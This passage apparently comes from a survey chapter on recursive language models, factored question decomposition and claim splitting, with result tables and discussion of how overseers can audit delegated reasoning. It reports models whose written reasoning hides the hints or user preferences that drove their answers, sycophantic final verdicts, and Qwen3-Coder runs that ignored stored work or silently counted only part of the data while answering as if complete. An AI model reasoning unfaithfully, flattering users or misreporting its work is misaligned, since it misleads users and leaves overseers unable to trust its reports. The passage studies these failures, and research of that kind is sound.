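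The number of calls is worse, and can grow like 4^*t* for a computation of *t* steps. Each question about one step leads to several about the step before, and because the system doesn't store earlier answers, it asks the same questions repeatedly. A 20-step computation can take about 1.1 trillion calls, although there are fewer than 1,000 different questions. The basic model doesn't include storage, but if the system stored and reused every answer, the total work would be exponential in *S* instead of doubly exponential.

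The theorems also don't help with long documents, because every context that needs the input must have room for it. If the answer is hidden somewhere in a text too long for the window, recursion is useful only once something else has found the right passage. (How much depth helps prompted models that search such texts piece by piece is an empirical matter for a later section.)

Finally, every step has to be right. The proofs construct a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that follows the rules perfectly, but they don't show that training would produce one. More calls mean more chances of a mistake, so even a tiny error rate would matter at this scale. Yang and colleagues reply that a single chain of thought of the same length would have this problem too, and that deleting a child's working at least stops its mistakes from confusing other copies. Deletion does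 contain mistakes in the working, but a wrong answer still goes up to the parent, without the working that led to it. An overseer can't see that working either unless the system keeps a log.

### Logic puzzles and small Go boards

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on two search problems, the first of which was SAT puzzles written as short stories. In one story, scientists are deciding whether to join a project, under conditions such as "Either Alice joins or Carol joins." The model tries "Alice joins" and calls a copy of itself to solve the rest of the puzzle. If the copy returns "No", the model tries "Alice does not join". If that also fails, it returns "No". The depth is at most the number of people in the story, but the number of calls can double with each additional person. With 15 people, a complete search would take 65,535 contexts.

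The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on records of such searches. They trained it only on puzzles with up to 30 conditions, then tested it on 100 new puzzles at each of three difficulty levels.

| Accuracy on SAT puzzles (%) | Easy (4–19 conditions) | Medium (20–30) | Hard (31–50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model, 3 billion parameters | 98 | 95 | 64 |
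| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A model trained on easier puzzles did better than chance on harder ones, though with 100 puzzles its true accuracy could be from about 54% to 73%. The comparison with the larger models is weak evidence about recursion, because those models are old by now and nobody had trained them on this task. A fairer test would have fine-tuned the same small model to write the whole search in one context. Testing on SAT also can't show the gap between fixed and unlimited depth, because a backtracking search needs very little memory, so a model that summarized its notes could in principle carry out the search too.

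The copies return only "Yes" or "No". As in the earlier search for divisors, a positive result is easier to check than a negative one. An overseer could easily check the list of choices behind a "Yes", but a "No" depends on every failed branch.

The Go experiment was better controlled. The task was to decide whether the player to move on a 4×4 board can force a win. A position is winning if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and losing if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. An exact solver produced proofs using this definition, and the researchers trained three very small models from scratch on the same proofs. The models had the same design, with about 3 million parameters each. One wrote the whole proof as an ordinary chain of thought, the second used a single context but replaced finished parts with their results (a method called PENCIL), and the third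 made recursive calls.

| Result (%) | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof predicted correctly, searches like those in training | 73.4 | 71.0 | 91.8 |
| Whole proof predicted correctly, longer searches | 1.0 | 5.6 | 38.5 |
| Right final answer, searches like those in training | 96.9 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| Right final answer with a valid proof, same searches | 81.6 | 90.6 | 96.9 |

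The size of the gap between 38.5% and 1.0% on longer searches depends on the scoring. A model had to predict every token of a proof correctly, and the longer proofs ran to thousands of tokens. If errors were spread evenly, the figures would correspond very roughly to one wrong token in 10,000 for the recursive model and one in 1,500 for the chain of thought, which is still a sizable difference. However, the models received the correct preceding text at each step, so this part of the test doesn't show how often they would have finished a long search on their own.

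For an overseer, the last two rows matter more. In these tests each model produced the whole search itself. The chain-of-thought model gave the right answer with an invalid proof on about 15% of the positions, compared with about 2% for the recursive model. Someone who looked only at final answers would miss this difference and think the three methods about equally good. Yang and colleagues suggest that on such a small board a model can sometimes get the answer through a shortcut, in which case the written proof isn't what produced it. They checked the proofs only on 256 positions like those in training.

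The recursive model also needed less context, with a maximum of 54 tokens at a time, compared with 595 for PENCIL and 16,356 for the chain of thought.

### Why separate contexts help with longer problems

Although the Go models all learned from the same proofs, one of them did much better than the others on longer searches. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same group, attributes the difference to the information available to each model during training.

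They trained small models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each stage. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16 and leaves 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model learned from complete calculations written out as an ordinary chain of thought, while the other, recursive model saw each subproblem in its own context. With enough examples, both became nearly perfect on new expressions of the same kind. This fits the paper's proof that a chain-of-thought model can imitate the recursive one with only slightly more layers and a constant factor more parameters.

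On calculations longer than any in training, the two came apart. The training records had at most 595 tokens.

| Length relative to the training limit | Separate contexts, accuracy (%) | Chain of thought, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 2–2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 3–5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

For most of these lengths, the chain of thought was about as accurate as guessing a digit. In a separate test, the researchers trained the models on calculations with a depth of at most 9 and tested them on ones more than twice as deep. The recursive model stayed accurate, while the chain of thought got steadily worse. So a model can work at greater depths than it was trained on, at least when subproblems look much the same at every level. The recursive model's accuracy did fall on the longest calculations, partly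 because some individual contexts were longer than any in its training data. Without those cases, its accuracy in the last row rises to 85.0%.

According to Yang and colleagues, a complete record gives the chain-of-thought model too many ways to get the right answer in training. To show this, they planted a misleading clue. One set of expressions had the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z was a long calculation. In training, they chose Y so that the final answer always equaled the value of Z. If Z is 3, squaring twice leaves 1, and adding Y = 2 gives 3 again. A model that can see the whole record can copy the 3, but the recursive model's root can't, because the squaring happens in other contexts and only the 1 comes back. They then changed Y so that copying gave the wrong answer. With Y = 5, the right answer is 6, but a model that copies still answers 3. The chain-of-thought model was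 then right 7.0% of the time and gave the copied value 92.7% of the time, while the recursive model was right 87.3% of the time. Five other planted clues had similar effects.

A second theorem in the paper describes this failure more generally. Suppose a model has learned a rule that fits all the training records and is simpler than any rule based on the subproblem's own text. Then the model will get at least one subproblem wrong when it appears by itself, even though the model answered it correctly inside a training record. Testing the model on more records like the training records would never reveal this error.

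Separate contexts protect against a shortcut only if they hide the clue it relies on. When the value returned to the root revealed the clue, the recursive model could learn the same shortcut. The researchers left such cases out of their main results to isolate the effect of visibility. The models were also tiny, and the training data showed them exactly how to divide every problem, the part that people in Ought's trials found hard.

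The argument also assumes that the right answer to a subproblem depends only on its text. This is true of arithmetic but wasn't always true of Ought's film reviews, where the evidence against a false claim could be scattered across the whole review. A judge who saw more of a review would have had more chances to be misled, but also some chance of noticing that evidence.

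## Answering subquestions in separate contexts: accuracy and faithfulness

In the arithmetic experiments, separate contexts stopped small models from copying a planted clue. Three years earlier, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic had tried a similar separation on a general-purpose language model, using only prompts. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested whether separation makes a model's written reasoning a more accurate account of how it reached its answer. The model was a relative of Claude 1.3, which newer models have far surpassed, so the comparison between methods matters more than the exact scores. The approach is still current, and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) lists separately answered subproblems among the ways to make reasoning more faithful.

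### Three ways to answer one question

One of the questions in the study was "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons in free text and then picks yes or no. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it writes and answers one subquestion at a time, first that The Shins formed in 1996, then that Paramore formed in 2004. This all happens in one context, which already contains the root question, the answer options and the earlier answer when the model writes "2004". In *factored decomposition*, the model writes only the list of subquestions. A fresh copy of the model answers each one without the root question in its context. A final call then receives the root question with all the subquestions and answers, and picks an option.

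Some subquestions depend on the answers to others. To find the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's top scorer, the model must first learn who the top scorer is. Factored decomposition therefore runs in rounds. In each round, copies of the model answer the subquestions they can, and the model then fills those answers into the remaining subquestions and revises the list. It ends the process by writing a marker that means it has enough information.

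The copies can't delegate any further, so the depth is 1. The model sets the width and the number of rounds, and is instructed not to split the question more than necessary. The paper gives no upper limit on either, and the researchers didn't vary them. Not counting extra samples, the Shins question takes five calls (one to write the list, two to answer it, one to stop and one to combine the answers), compared with two for a chain of thought. The study can therefore show the effect of separate contexts, but not of capping subquestions at two or adding a second level of delegation.

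### Cutting, corrupting and biasing the reasoning

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested faithfulness in three ways, each meant to reveal what *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a direct shortcut from the question to the answer, bypassing the written reasoning. They first cut the reasoning short, giving the model none of its steps, then only the first, then the first two, and asking for an answer each time. A model that relies on its reasoning should need most of the steps to reach the answer it gives with all of them. If it is given only the fact that The Shins formed in 1996, for example, its answer should be a guess.

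The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. Another copy of the model rewrote one step to make it false, the model redid the later steps, and the researchers checked whether the final answer changed. In one case, the altered step described Disturbed, an American metal band, as a British hip hop band. The model then answered "no" when asked whether Disturbed and another group were both American rock bands, as it should if it was using the text. In another case, the altered chain of thought included the claim that seeing a full moon turns people into werewolves, but two steps later the model concluded that nothing special happens.

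The last test added a bias to the prompt. Either the user suggested that a wrong option was probably correct, or every worked example had "A" as its right answer. The researchers found no mention of either bias in the reasoning they read. Faithful reasoning would mention a bias that affected the answer, so a drop in accuracy without any mention of the bias is a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets.

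| Result | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by cutting the reasoning (%, average over cuts) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example answer is "A" (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

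Factored decomposition did best on all the faithfulness tests, although the differences in the last row are small and the researchers attributed the gain of 2.1 points to noise. It was also the least accurate of the three methods. The model scored 79.7% when given worked examples but no chance to reason, so factored decomposition lost about two thirds of what a chain of thought gains. On elementary science questions, it did worse than answering directly (85.7% against 88.0%).

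Decomposition in one context barely reduced accuracy and made the model much more sensitive to inserted mistakes. But the user's suggestion misled the model more than it did with an ordinary chain of thought. So the question-and-answer format seems to explain most of the increased sensitivity, while resistance to suggestions seems to come from the separate contexts.

Part of the improvement may come from the prompts. In factored decomposition, the prompt for the final call included an assurance that the subanswers were correct and an instruction to defer to them. The other two methods had no such instruction, so it can't explain why decomposition in one context reached 28.7%, but it may have helped factored decomposition on the tests that cut or corrupted the reasoning. Deferring also has a drawback, because the model will follow wrong subanswers too.

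Even the best method, factored decomposition, was far from fully faithful. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that more than two thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer, but only about a third of answers changed with this method.

### What a fresh context hides

The copy of the model that gives the date for Paramore isn't told which answer the user prefers, so it can't adjust the date to support it. A model writing an ordinary chain of thought can start from the preferred answer and produce steps that lead to it. But the copy may also lack information it needs. The prompts allowed it to reply "Unknown", for instance when a subquestion asked for the name of "the dog" without saying which dog. The model sometimes re-asked a failed subquestion in a form that still made no sense on its own.

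Newer models still have the problem that separate contexts are meant to solve. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models mention a hint they relied on less than 20% of the time, though such models are generally more faithful than ordinary ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points to evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. That matters for the 2023 results, because the model could answer about four in five of those questions without writing any reasoning. The gap between the methods might be smaller on harder questions. (How the length of reasoning affects monitoring is a matter for the section on reasoning models.)

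Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested hiding information more directly, using GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They asked for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. By one measure, telling GPT-4.1 to answer as if it didn't know these facts more than doubled the gap between its answers and those it gave when the facts were absent. When shown the answer of a fresh copy of itself that had never seen the facts, GPT-4.1 mostly adopted that answer, and the measurable bias for or against particular groups disappeared.

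The researchers had written those blinded prompts themselves. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own prompts for a copy, it never stated the person's race or gender, but in 18% to 33% of cases, depending on the instruction, it used a pronoun that revealed the person's gender. Some prompts left out too much, omitting the question itself as if the copy could see the earlier conversation. A model that delegates has to avoid both errors, and neither can be detected from the copy's answer alone.

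### How finely to split

Most research on how many pieces to split a problem into is about fact-checking, where a system splits a text into smaller claims, looks up evidence for each and combines the verdicts. The most systematic experiment is in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024), which used GPT-4o to split each of 3,000 passages into an exact number of pieces. The passages came from a chatbot's answers and were one to nine sentences long. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses.

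| Number of pieces | 1 sentence | 3 sentences | 5 sentences | 9 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no splitting) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Splitting a single sentence only did harm. A five-sentence passage did best with three or four pieces and a nine-sentence passage with six, so any fixed number would be wrong for many inputs. Hu and colleagues explain this with a simple model, in which the gain from splitting is

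*A*(piece) × (1 − *E*) − *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*).

*A* is the checker's accuracy on a piece or on the whole text, *e* is the error rate of one search for evidence, and *E* is the combined error from splitting and from all the searches. The paper doesn't measure *e* or *E*, so this example uses invented values of 5% for *e* and 20% for *E*. Splitting the text raises the overall accuracy of a weak checker, which is right on 70% of whole texts and 90% of pieces, from 66.5% to 72%. It lowers the overall accuracy of a strong checker, which is right on 90% of whole texts and 95% of pieces, from 85.5% to 76%.

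Their measurements show the same pattern. On claims from Wikipedia, splitting into about four pieces raised a weak checker's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) from 54.8% to 56.9%. The same splits lowered a stronger checker's balanced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.1%. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the stronger checker, found that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but cost two to four times as much. In a later test on numerical claims, *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that subquestions lowered accuracy because some of them drew the model into side issues.

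An intermediate number of subquestions also worked best in more recent work outside fact-checking. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) describes a model that grades AI-generated output by writing and answering subquestions about what the prompt required. Its average scoring error was 0.083 with up to 10 subquestions, 0.039 with 11 to 20, and 0.072 with 21 to 30. With too many, it began to check for requirements that weren't in the prompt.

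If the right number of subquestions is unknown, asking too many may be safer than asking too few. *From Query to Logic* (2025) compared the number of subquestions a model wrote with the number of steps each question needed. F1 was 0.408 with one subquestion too few, 0.479 with the exact number and 0.686 with one too many. But the model chose how many to write, so the three groups contain different questions, and some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

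A model can also treat a cap as a target. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) prompted a model for at most five search queries per question. On one dataset, the model wrote exactly five queries 98.6% of the time, even though 67.4% of the questions needed only two facts. An overseer therefore couldn't use the number of queries to judge how hard the model found a question.

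The best size for each piece of a claim also depends on the model checking it. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that one small model was most confident when each piece held a single fact, while another was most confident with four.

The evidence supplied with each subclaim may matter more than the subclaim's size. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested Qwen3-14B on 399 rumors from Twitter. The model scored an F1 of 0.564 when given the whole claim and all the evidence, and 0.627 when given subclaims, the correct verdict on each, and only the evidence relevant to each.

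Those verdicts came from human annotators, whom a working system would not have. Without them, the model scored 0.549, slightly worse than with no splitting. With verdicts from a model, it scored 0.596 when each subclaim had its own evidence, but 0.434 when the full evidence followed every subclaim. Akhter and colleagues also found that verdicts from a much weaker labeler, which marked 35% of subclaims "unverified", led to final scores about as good as those from Qwen's own verdicts. They conclude that declining to answer does less damage than a confident mistake, though the weak labeler's results varied a lot between runs. If they are right, the option to reply "Unknown" in factored decomposition is useful, provided that the final call takes that reply into account.

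### Faithful reasoning that misleads

A model can pass all of these faithfulness tests and still be dishonest. Suppose a user who clearly wants to buy a used car asks whether they should. The model writes subquestions about whether the mileage is low, the paint is in good condition and the price is below average. Three fresh copies of the model correctly answer yes, and the final call recommends the car because of those answers. The reasoning is faithful, since a no to any subquestion would have changed the recommendation. But the model's context included a report of flood damage when it wrote the subquestions, and none of them asked about it.

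A user's suggestion can still bias the answer under factored decomposition, because the model that writes the subquestions sees the whole prompt, including the suggestion. In the 2023 study, a wrong suggestion from the user still lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. The suggestion may have slanted the subquestions, or the final call may have given a wrong answer despite good subanswers. The reported figures don't separate the two.

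Subquestions can bias an answer even when they aren't meant to mislead. One test question was "When should you watch out for vampires?", and the right option was that you shouldn't, because they aren't real. The model asked four subquestions, all about folklore. In the last, it asked when one should watch out, given everything so far, and a copy of the model replied "During a new moon". In the final call, the model chose "in dark places". The subquestions had turned a question about the real world into one about folklore, so answering them carefully couldn't correct the error.

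Radhakrishnan and colleagues also ran a test in which users described their own views before asking about politics, philosophy or language technology. A model that ignored those views would disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed 4.7% of the time with a chain of thought and 14.7% of the time with factored decomposition. The researchers don't count this as a gain in faithfulness. In its chain of thought, the model often stated that it was choosing an answer to suit the user, so that reasoning may have been faithful even though the model was flattering the user. Factored decomposition probably did better only because the model failed to pass the user's views on to the copies of itself that answered the subquestions.

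Christian and Mazor found more direct evidence of slanted answers at the final step. They wrote 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing over dirty dishes, and gave the model both sides' accounts, labeled to show which was the user's. They then showed it the verdict of a copy that hadn't been told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted that verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor take this to mean that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The gap is small and could have other causes, but an overseer can at least see each time the model rejected the copy's verdict, since that verdict and the final answer are both on record.

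Training a system to split claims can make its splits worse. Lu and colleagues trained a small network to decide when to split a claim further, and rewarded it when the checker became more confident. On text from one AI search engine, accuracy rose along with confidence. On claims from ChatGPT that contained four facts each, the trained splitter produced the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy of the five methods they compared, in all three set-ups. In one set-up, its confidence was 0.82 and its accuracy 0.75, compared with 0.73 and 0.84 for a standard method. This happened without any intent to deceive. Lu and colleagues blame the weakness of the checker, a model with 8 billion parameters. An overseer who rewards a system for convincing breakdowns could run into the same problem.

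A missing subquestion is harder to catch than an overruled answer, because nothing in the record points to it. The overseer of the car recommendation would have to think of flood damage unprompted. A partial remedy would be to have a copy that can't see the user's wishes write the subquestions as well. That would remove one reason to leave something out, but the copy could still omit things through carelessness. Hu and colleagues found that a splitting method designed to keep only checkable claims tended to drop important context, even though there was no user to please.

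## Recursive language models with a depth cap of zero to three

In factored decomposition, the model writes out every subquestion itself, which keeps the number small. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system for texts too long for a model's context. In this system, the model writes code that calls other models, so a three-line loop can generate thousands of subquestions. The paper reports results for depth caps of 0, 1, 2 and 3. These show how an extra level of delegation affects real models, which make mistakes, unlike the perfect workers in the depth theorems.

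### A prompt stored outside the model

A language model normally reads its whole prompt. In a recursive language model, the system stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the root model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. On each turn, the root model writes code, and the system runs it and returns a shortened version of the printed output. The code can search the text, split it and send pieces to other models. Their replies are stored in new variables so that they don't fill the root model's context. The run ends when the root model submits a variable or a short text as its answer.

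In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5 had to search 1,000 documents, totaling 8.3 million tokens, to find who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. It searched for words it expected to find, such as "festival" and the names of likely stews, then sent one promising document to a second model, which named the winner as Maria Dalmacio. Two more calls confirmed this. The run cost about eight cents, and an overseer could check the answer by opening a single document.

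The depth cap determines what the code can call. With a cap of 0, the code can search and calculate but can't call another model. With a cap of 1, it can call plain models, which read text and reply. With a cap of 2, it can also start helpers that have their own Python sessions and can call plain models. With a cap of 3, those helpers can start helpers too. At the lowest level, any request for a helper becomes a call to a plain model. The design limits the number of turns but not the width, since a single turn can launch any number of calls.

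### Four tasks at four depths

Zhang and colleagues tested two models from 2025, GPT-5 (with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering its calls) and Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight programming model. Newer models are much stronger, but few researchers have repeated the comparison.

The four tasks need different amounts of reading. BrowseComp-Plus has questions like the one about the festival, whose answers depend on a few documents out of 1,000. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about a software repository. In OOLONG, the system gets a list of thousands of trivia questions and must work out, for example, whether more of them call for a number than for a description. Keywords are little help because nearly every line needs reading. OOLONG-Pairs uses a shorter list, and the system must find every pair of users who meet some condition, such as having both asked about a place or a number. In one case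 131 users qualified, which makes 8,515 pairs.

The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost of a run in brackets.

| Model and depth cap | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompt in context | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| GPT-5, cap 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| GPT-5, cap 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
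| GPT-5, cap 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| GPT-5, cap 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
| Qwen3-Coder, prompt in context | 20.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 36.0 ($0.06) | 0.1 ($0.05) |
| Qwen3-Coder, cap 0 | 66.0 ($0.18) | 46.0 ($0.82) | 43.5 ($0.32) | 17.3 ($1.77) |
| Qwen3-Coder, cap 1 | 56.0 ($0.92) | 44.7 ($0.84) | 48.0 ($0.61) | 23.1 ($1.02) |
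| Qwen3-Coder, cap 2 | 54.0 ($1.88) | 68.0 ($1.05) | 26.0 ($1.03) | 19.0 ($1.61) |
| Qwen3-Coder, cap 3 | 44.0 ($1.65) | 68.7 ($1.10) | 32.0 ($0.80) | 21.1 ($1.67) |

Much of the improvement over an ordinary prompt comes from storing the text outside the model, which requires no delegation. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the documents don't fit in GPT-5's context, GPT-5 scores 88% with a cap of 0. The exception is OOLONG, where GPT-5 does worse with code alone than with the text in its prompt, because it needs the first level of calls to read the lines.

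Raising the depth cap above one clearly improves GPT-5's score only on OOLONG-Pairs. Its average over the four tasks rises from 56.5 at a cap of zero to 66.8 at one, 70.0 at two and 71.0 at three. Qwen3-Coder's average changes little (43.2, 43.0, 41.8 and 41.5), although its score falls sharply on CodeQA and rises sharply on BrowseComp-Plus.

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The CodeQA scores are all even numbers, which is consistent with a 50-question test. If so, GPT-5's fall from 66 to 58 is a difference of four questions. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, though GPT-5's score rises with each increase in the cap. The most reliable result is Qwen3-Coder's on BrowseComp-Plus, where it answered 67 of 150 questions correctly with a cap of 1 and 102 with a cap of 2.

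Two groups got opposite results on CodeQA when they let Qwen3-Coder make a first level of calls to other models. Its score fell from 66 to 56 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but rose from 53.8 to 59.8 in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), which used texts of at least 131,000 tokens. The second group matched this higher score without any calls by having the model use signs of its own uncertainty to revise its programs.

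### Why deeper helpers fail

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's losses to syntax errors, which are mistakes in the form of the code that stop it from running. Qwen3-Coder made far more of them than GPT-5, even in runs that ended with the right answer. A helper with its own Python session can fail this way because it has to write code, unlike a plain model that reads a page and replies. The helper's parent may then get nothing useful back.

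This account is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues counted the errors in runs with a cap of 1, where only the root writes code. The account also doesn't explain why the same error-prone model did so much better on BrowseComp-Plus with a cap of 2. Perhaps a batch of several hundred documents is still too much for one plain call, so a helper that can search the batch helps even if it sometimes crashes.

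Raising the cap from 1 to 2 also gives the helpers Python, along with the ability to delegate, and gives the root a longer prompt with an example of when to use the helpers. In principle, one round of labeling followed by ordinary code should be enough for OOLONG-Pairs, so GPT-5's gains there may come partly from helpers that can count and check their work in code, and only partly from dividing the task further.

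### Hundreds of calls for a simple question

The number of calls varied widely between models. GPT-5 made around ten for a typical OOLONG question, while Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 in the runs it got right. Before Zhang and colleagues added a warning about cost to its prompt, Qwen3-Coder tried to make a separate call for nearly every line, which came to thousands of calls for basic tasks. The smaller Qwen3-8B tended to make more calls when it was wrong than when it was right.

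A few very long runs account for much of the spending. The median run with a cap of 1 cost less than the median run of the ordinary model, but the average cost was higher. On OOLONG with a cap of 2, GPT-5's runs cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. A higher cap didn't always raise the cost. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 was cheaper and more accurate with a cap of 3 than with no delegation. On CodeQA, however, Qwen3-Coder cost nine times as much with a cap of 3 and scored 22 points lower.

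Two of Qwen3-Coder's runs show why an overseer can't trust an answer just because a lot of work preceded it. In the first, which cost $1.12, the model was given an OOLONG-Pairs question. It had other models label the entries and built a full list of pairs on its first turn, then kept checking and redid the work five times. When the system finally prompted it for an answer, it wrote a new, incorrect one instead of using the stored list. Someone who inspected the calls would have found sensible work, but the answer was unfaithful because it didn't come from that work.

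In the second run, the model had to determine whether one category was more common than another among 3,182 entries, and was explicitly told not to estimate. The main counting step printed in the paper made 382 calls but covered at most the first 1,000 entries. The model answered correctly but didn't mention this limit. An overseer would have to read the code to notice it, because counting 1,000 entries produces the same one-line reply as counting them all.

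A cap on the total number of calls prevents the largest bills. In DSPy's *RLM*, a version of the system in a programming library, each prompt counts toward the cap, even when the code sends many at once. A model that exceeds the cap gets an error message suggesting that it finish the job in plain Python. Zhang and colleagues found that models without sub-calls fell back on keyword rules, and on a task like OOLONG, a model that runs out of calls halfway might do the same for the remaining lines. The overseer should therefore look for that error in the log.

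*DAR* (2026), a study of reasoning with written rules, used DSPy with a limit of 10 turns and 50 calls. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the Airline task fell from 86.3% with a direct prompt to 12.5% with this set-up, and on SARA-Numeric it fell from 69.2% to 11.4%. On a task with a closed set of answers, accuracy barely changed, from 70.0% to 68.3%. The comparison has no run with a higher limit, so it doesn't show whether the limit contributed to the drops or the whole set-up was unsuited to the tasks.

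### Telling the model how to divide the problem

How a model uses one level of recursion can matter more than whether it has a second. Zhang and colleagues tested this on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose subproblems depend on each other's answers. They used GPT-5.2 with a depth cap of 1 throughout.

| Percentage solved | Overall | Math | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
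| Ordinary model | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Ordinary model with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| Recursive model | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive model with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Under the hints, the root first asks another model to list the subproblems and say which depend on which. It then sends them out in order, giving each call only the question and the earlier answers it needs, and checks every answer before using it. The root must do no math itself. Without the hints, the recursive model solved far fewer math problems than the ordinary one (5.6% against 26.0%), even though its ability to delegate was unchanged.

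Similar hints made the ordinary model worse overall. It could follow the plan only within one long chain of reasoning, which became muddled on the more program-like problems. So the hints and the separate contexts seem to help only when used together. But people who knew the benchmark wrote the hints, so part of the 65.6% is due to their decomposition rather than the model's.

### A reproduction at depth two

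Zhang and colleagues left depths beyond 1 to future research in the first version of their work. Wang (2026) tried a cap of 2 in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, using two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Wang tested them on OOLONG and on finding a number hidden in a long, unrelated text.

| Score (%) | Ordinary model | Cap 1 | Cap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, hidden number | 100 | 85 | 70 |
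| Kimi K2, hidden number | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek's average time to find the hidden number rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 with a cap of 1 and 344.5 with a cap of 2. Yet it used fewer tokens with a cap of 2 (20,100) than with a cap of 1 (25,200). Wang thinks some runs crashed early, while others got stuck in loops of sequential calls.

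Wang describes three ways the runs went wrong. In one, DeepSeek was asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text, but it stopped using the text and listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. In another, Kimi K2 put code meant for its workspace in its reply, returning a line of Python that would have printed the answer. In the third, DeepSeek spent more than 12 minutes on an OOLONG question, writing out each step and rechecking answers it already had, and then replied with an essay instead of the short answer the task required.

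Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink", but the evidence is weak. Each score comes from a single run of 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop from 85% to 70% is a difference of three questions and could easily be chance. The drop from 100% to 70% is harder to dismiss, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Kimi printed its line of code in a run with a cap of 1, so that failure can happen without deep recursion. The nuclear physics answer may also be partly due to the wording of the question, which asked for the magic numbers "for unknown". That looks like a template with a missing name, and a model that hadn't yet searched the text would have had little else to base an answer on.

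The most misleading figure is the 0% for the ordinary DeepSeek model on OOLONG. According to Wang's appendix, the model had found the answers but gave them in long explanations instead of the required format. The rise to 42.1% therefore can't show that recursion helped it reason. The OOLONG texts were also at most 65,536 tokens, short enough for models like these to read directly, so recursion could help less than on the longer texts it was designed for.

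### Training a model to hand over work

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) ran the best recent test of depth in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, a current open-weight model, on about 8,000 examples of a root model managing its calls well. The training raised the average score on eight long-text benchmarks from 46.1 to 58.5. The trained model, RLM-27B, delegated in 97% of runs, up from 43%, but its average number of calls rose only from 87 to 99.

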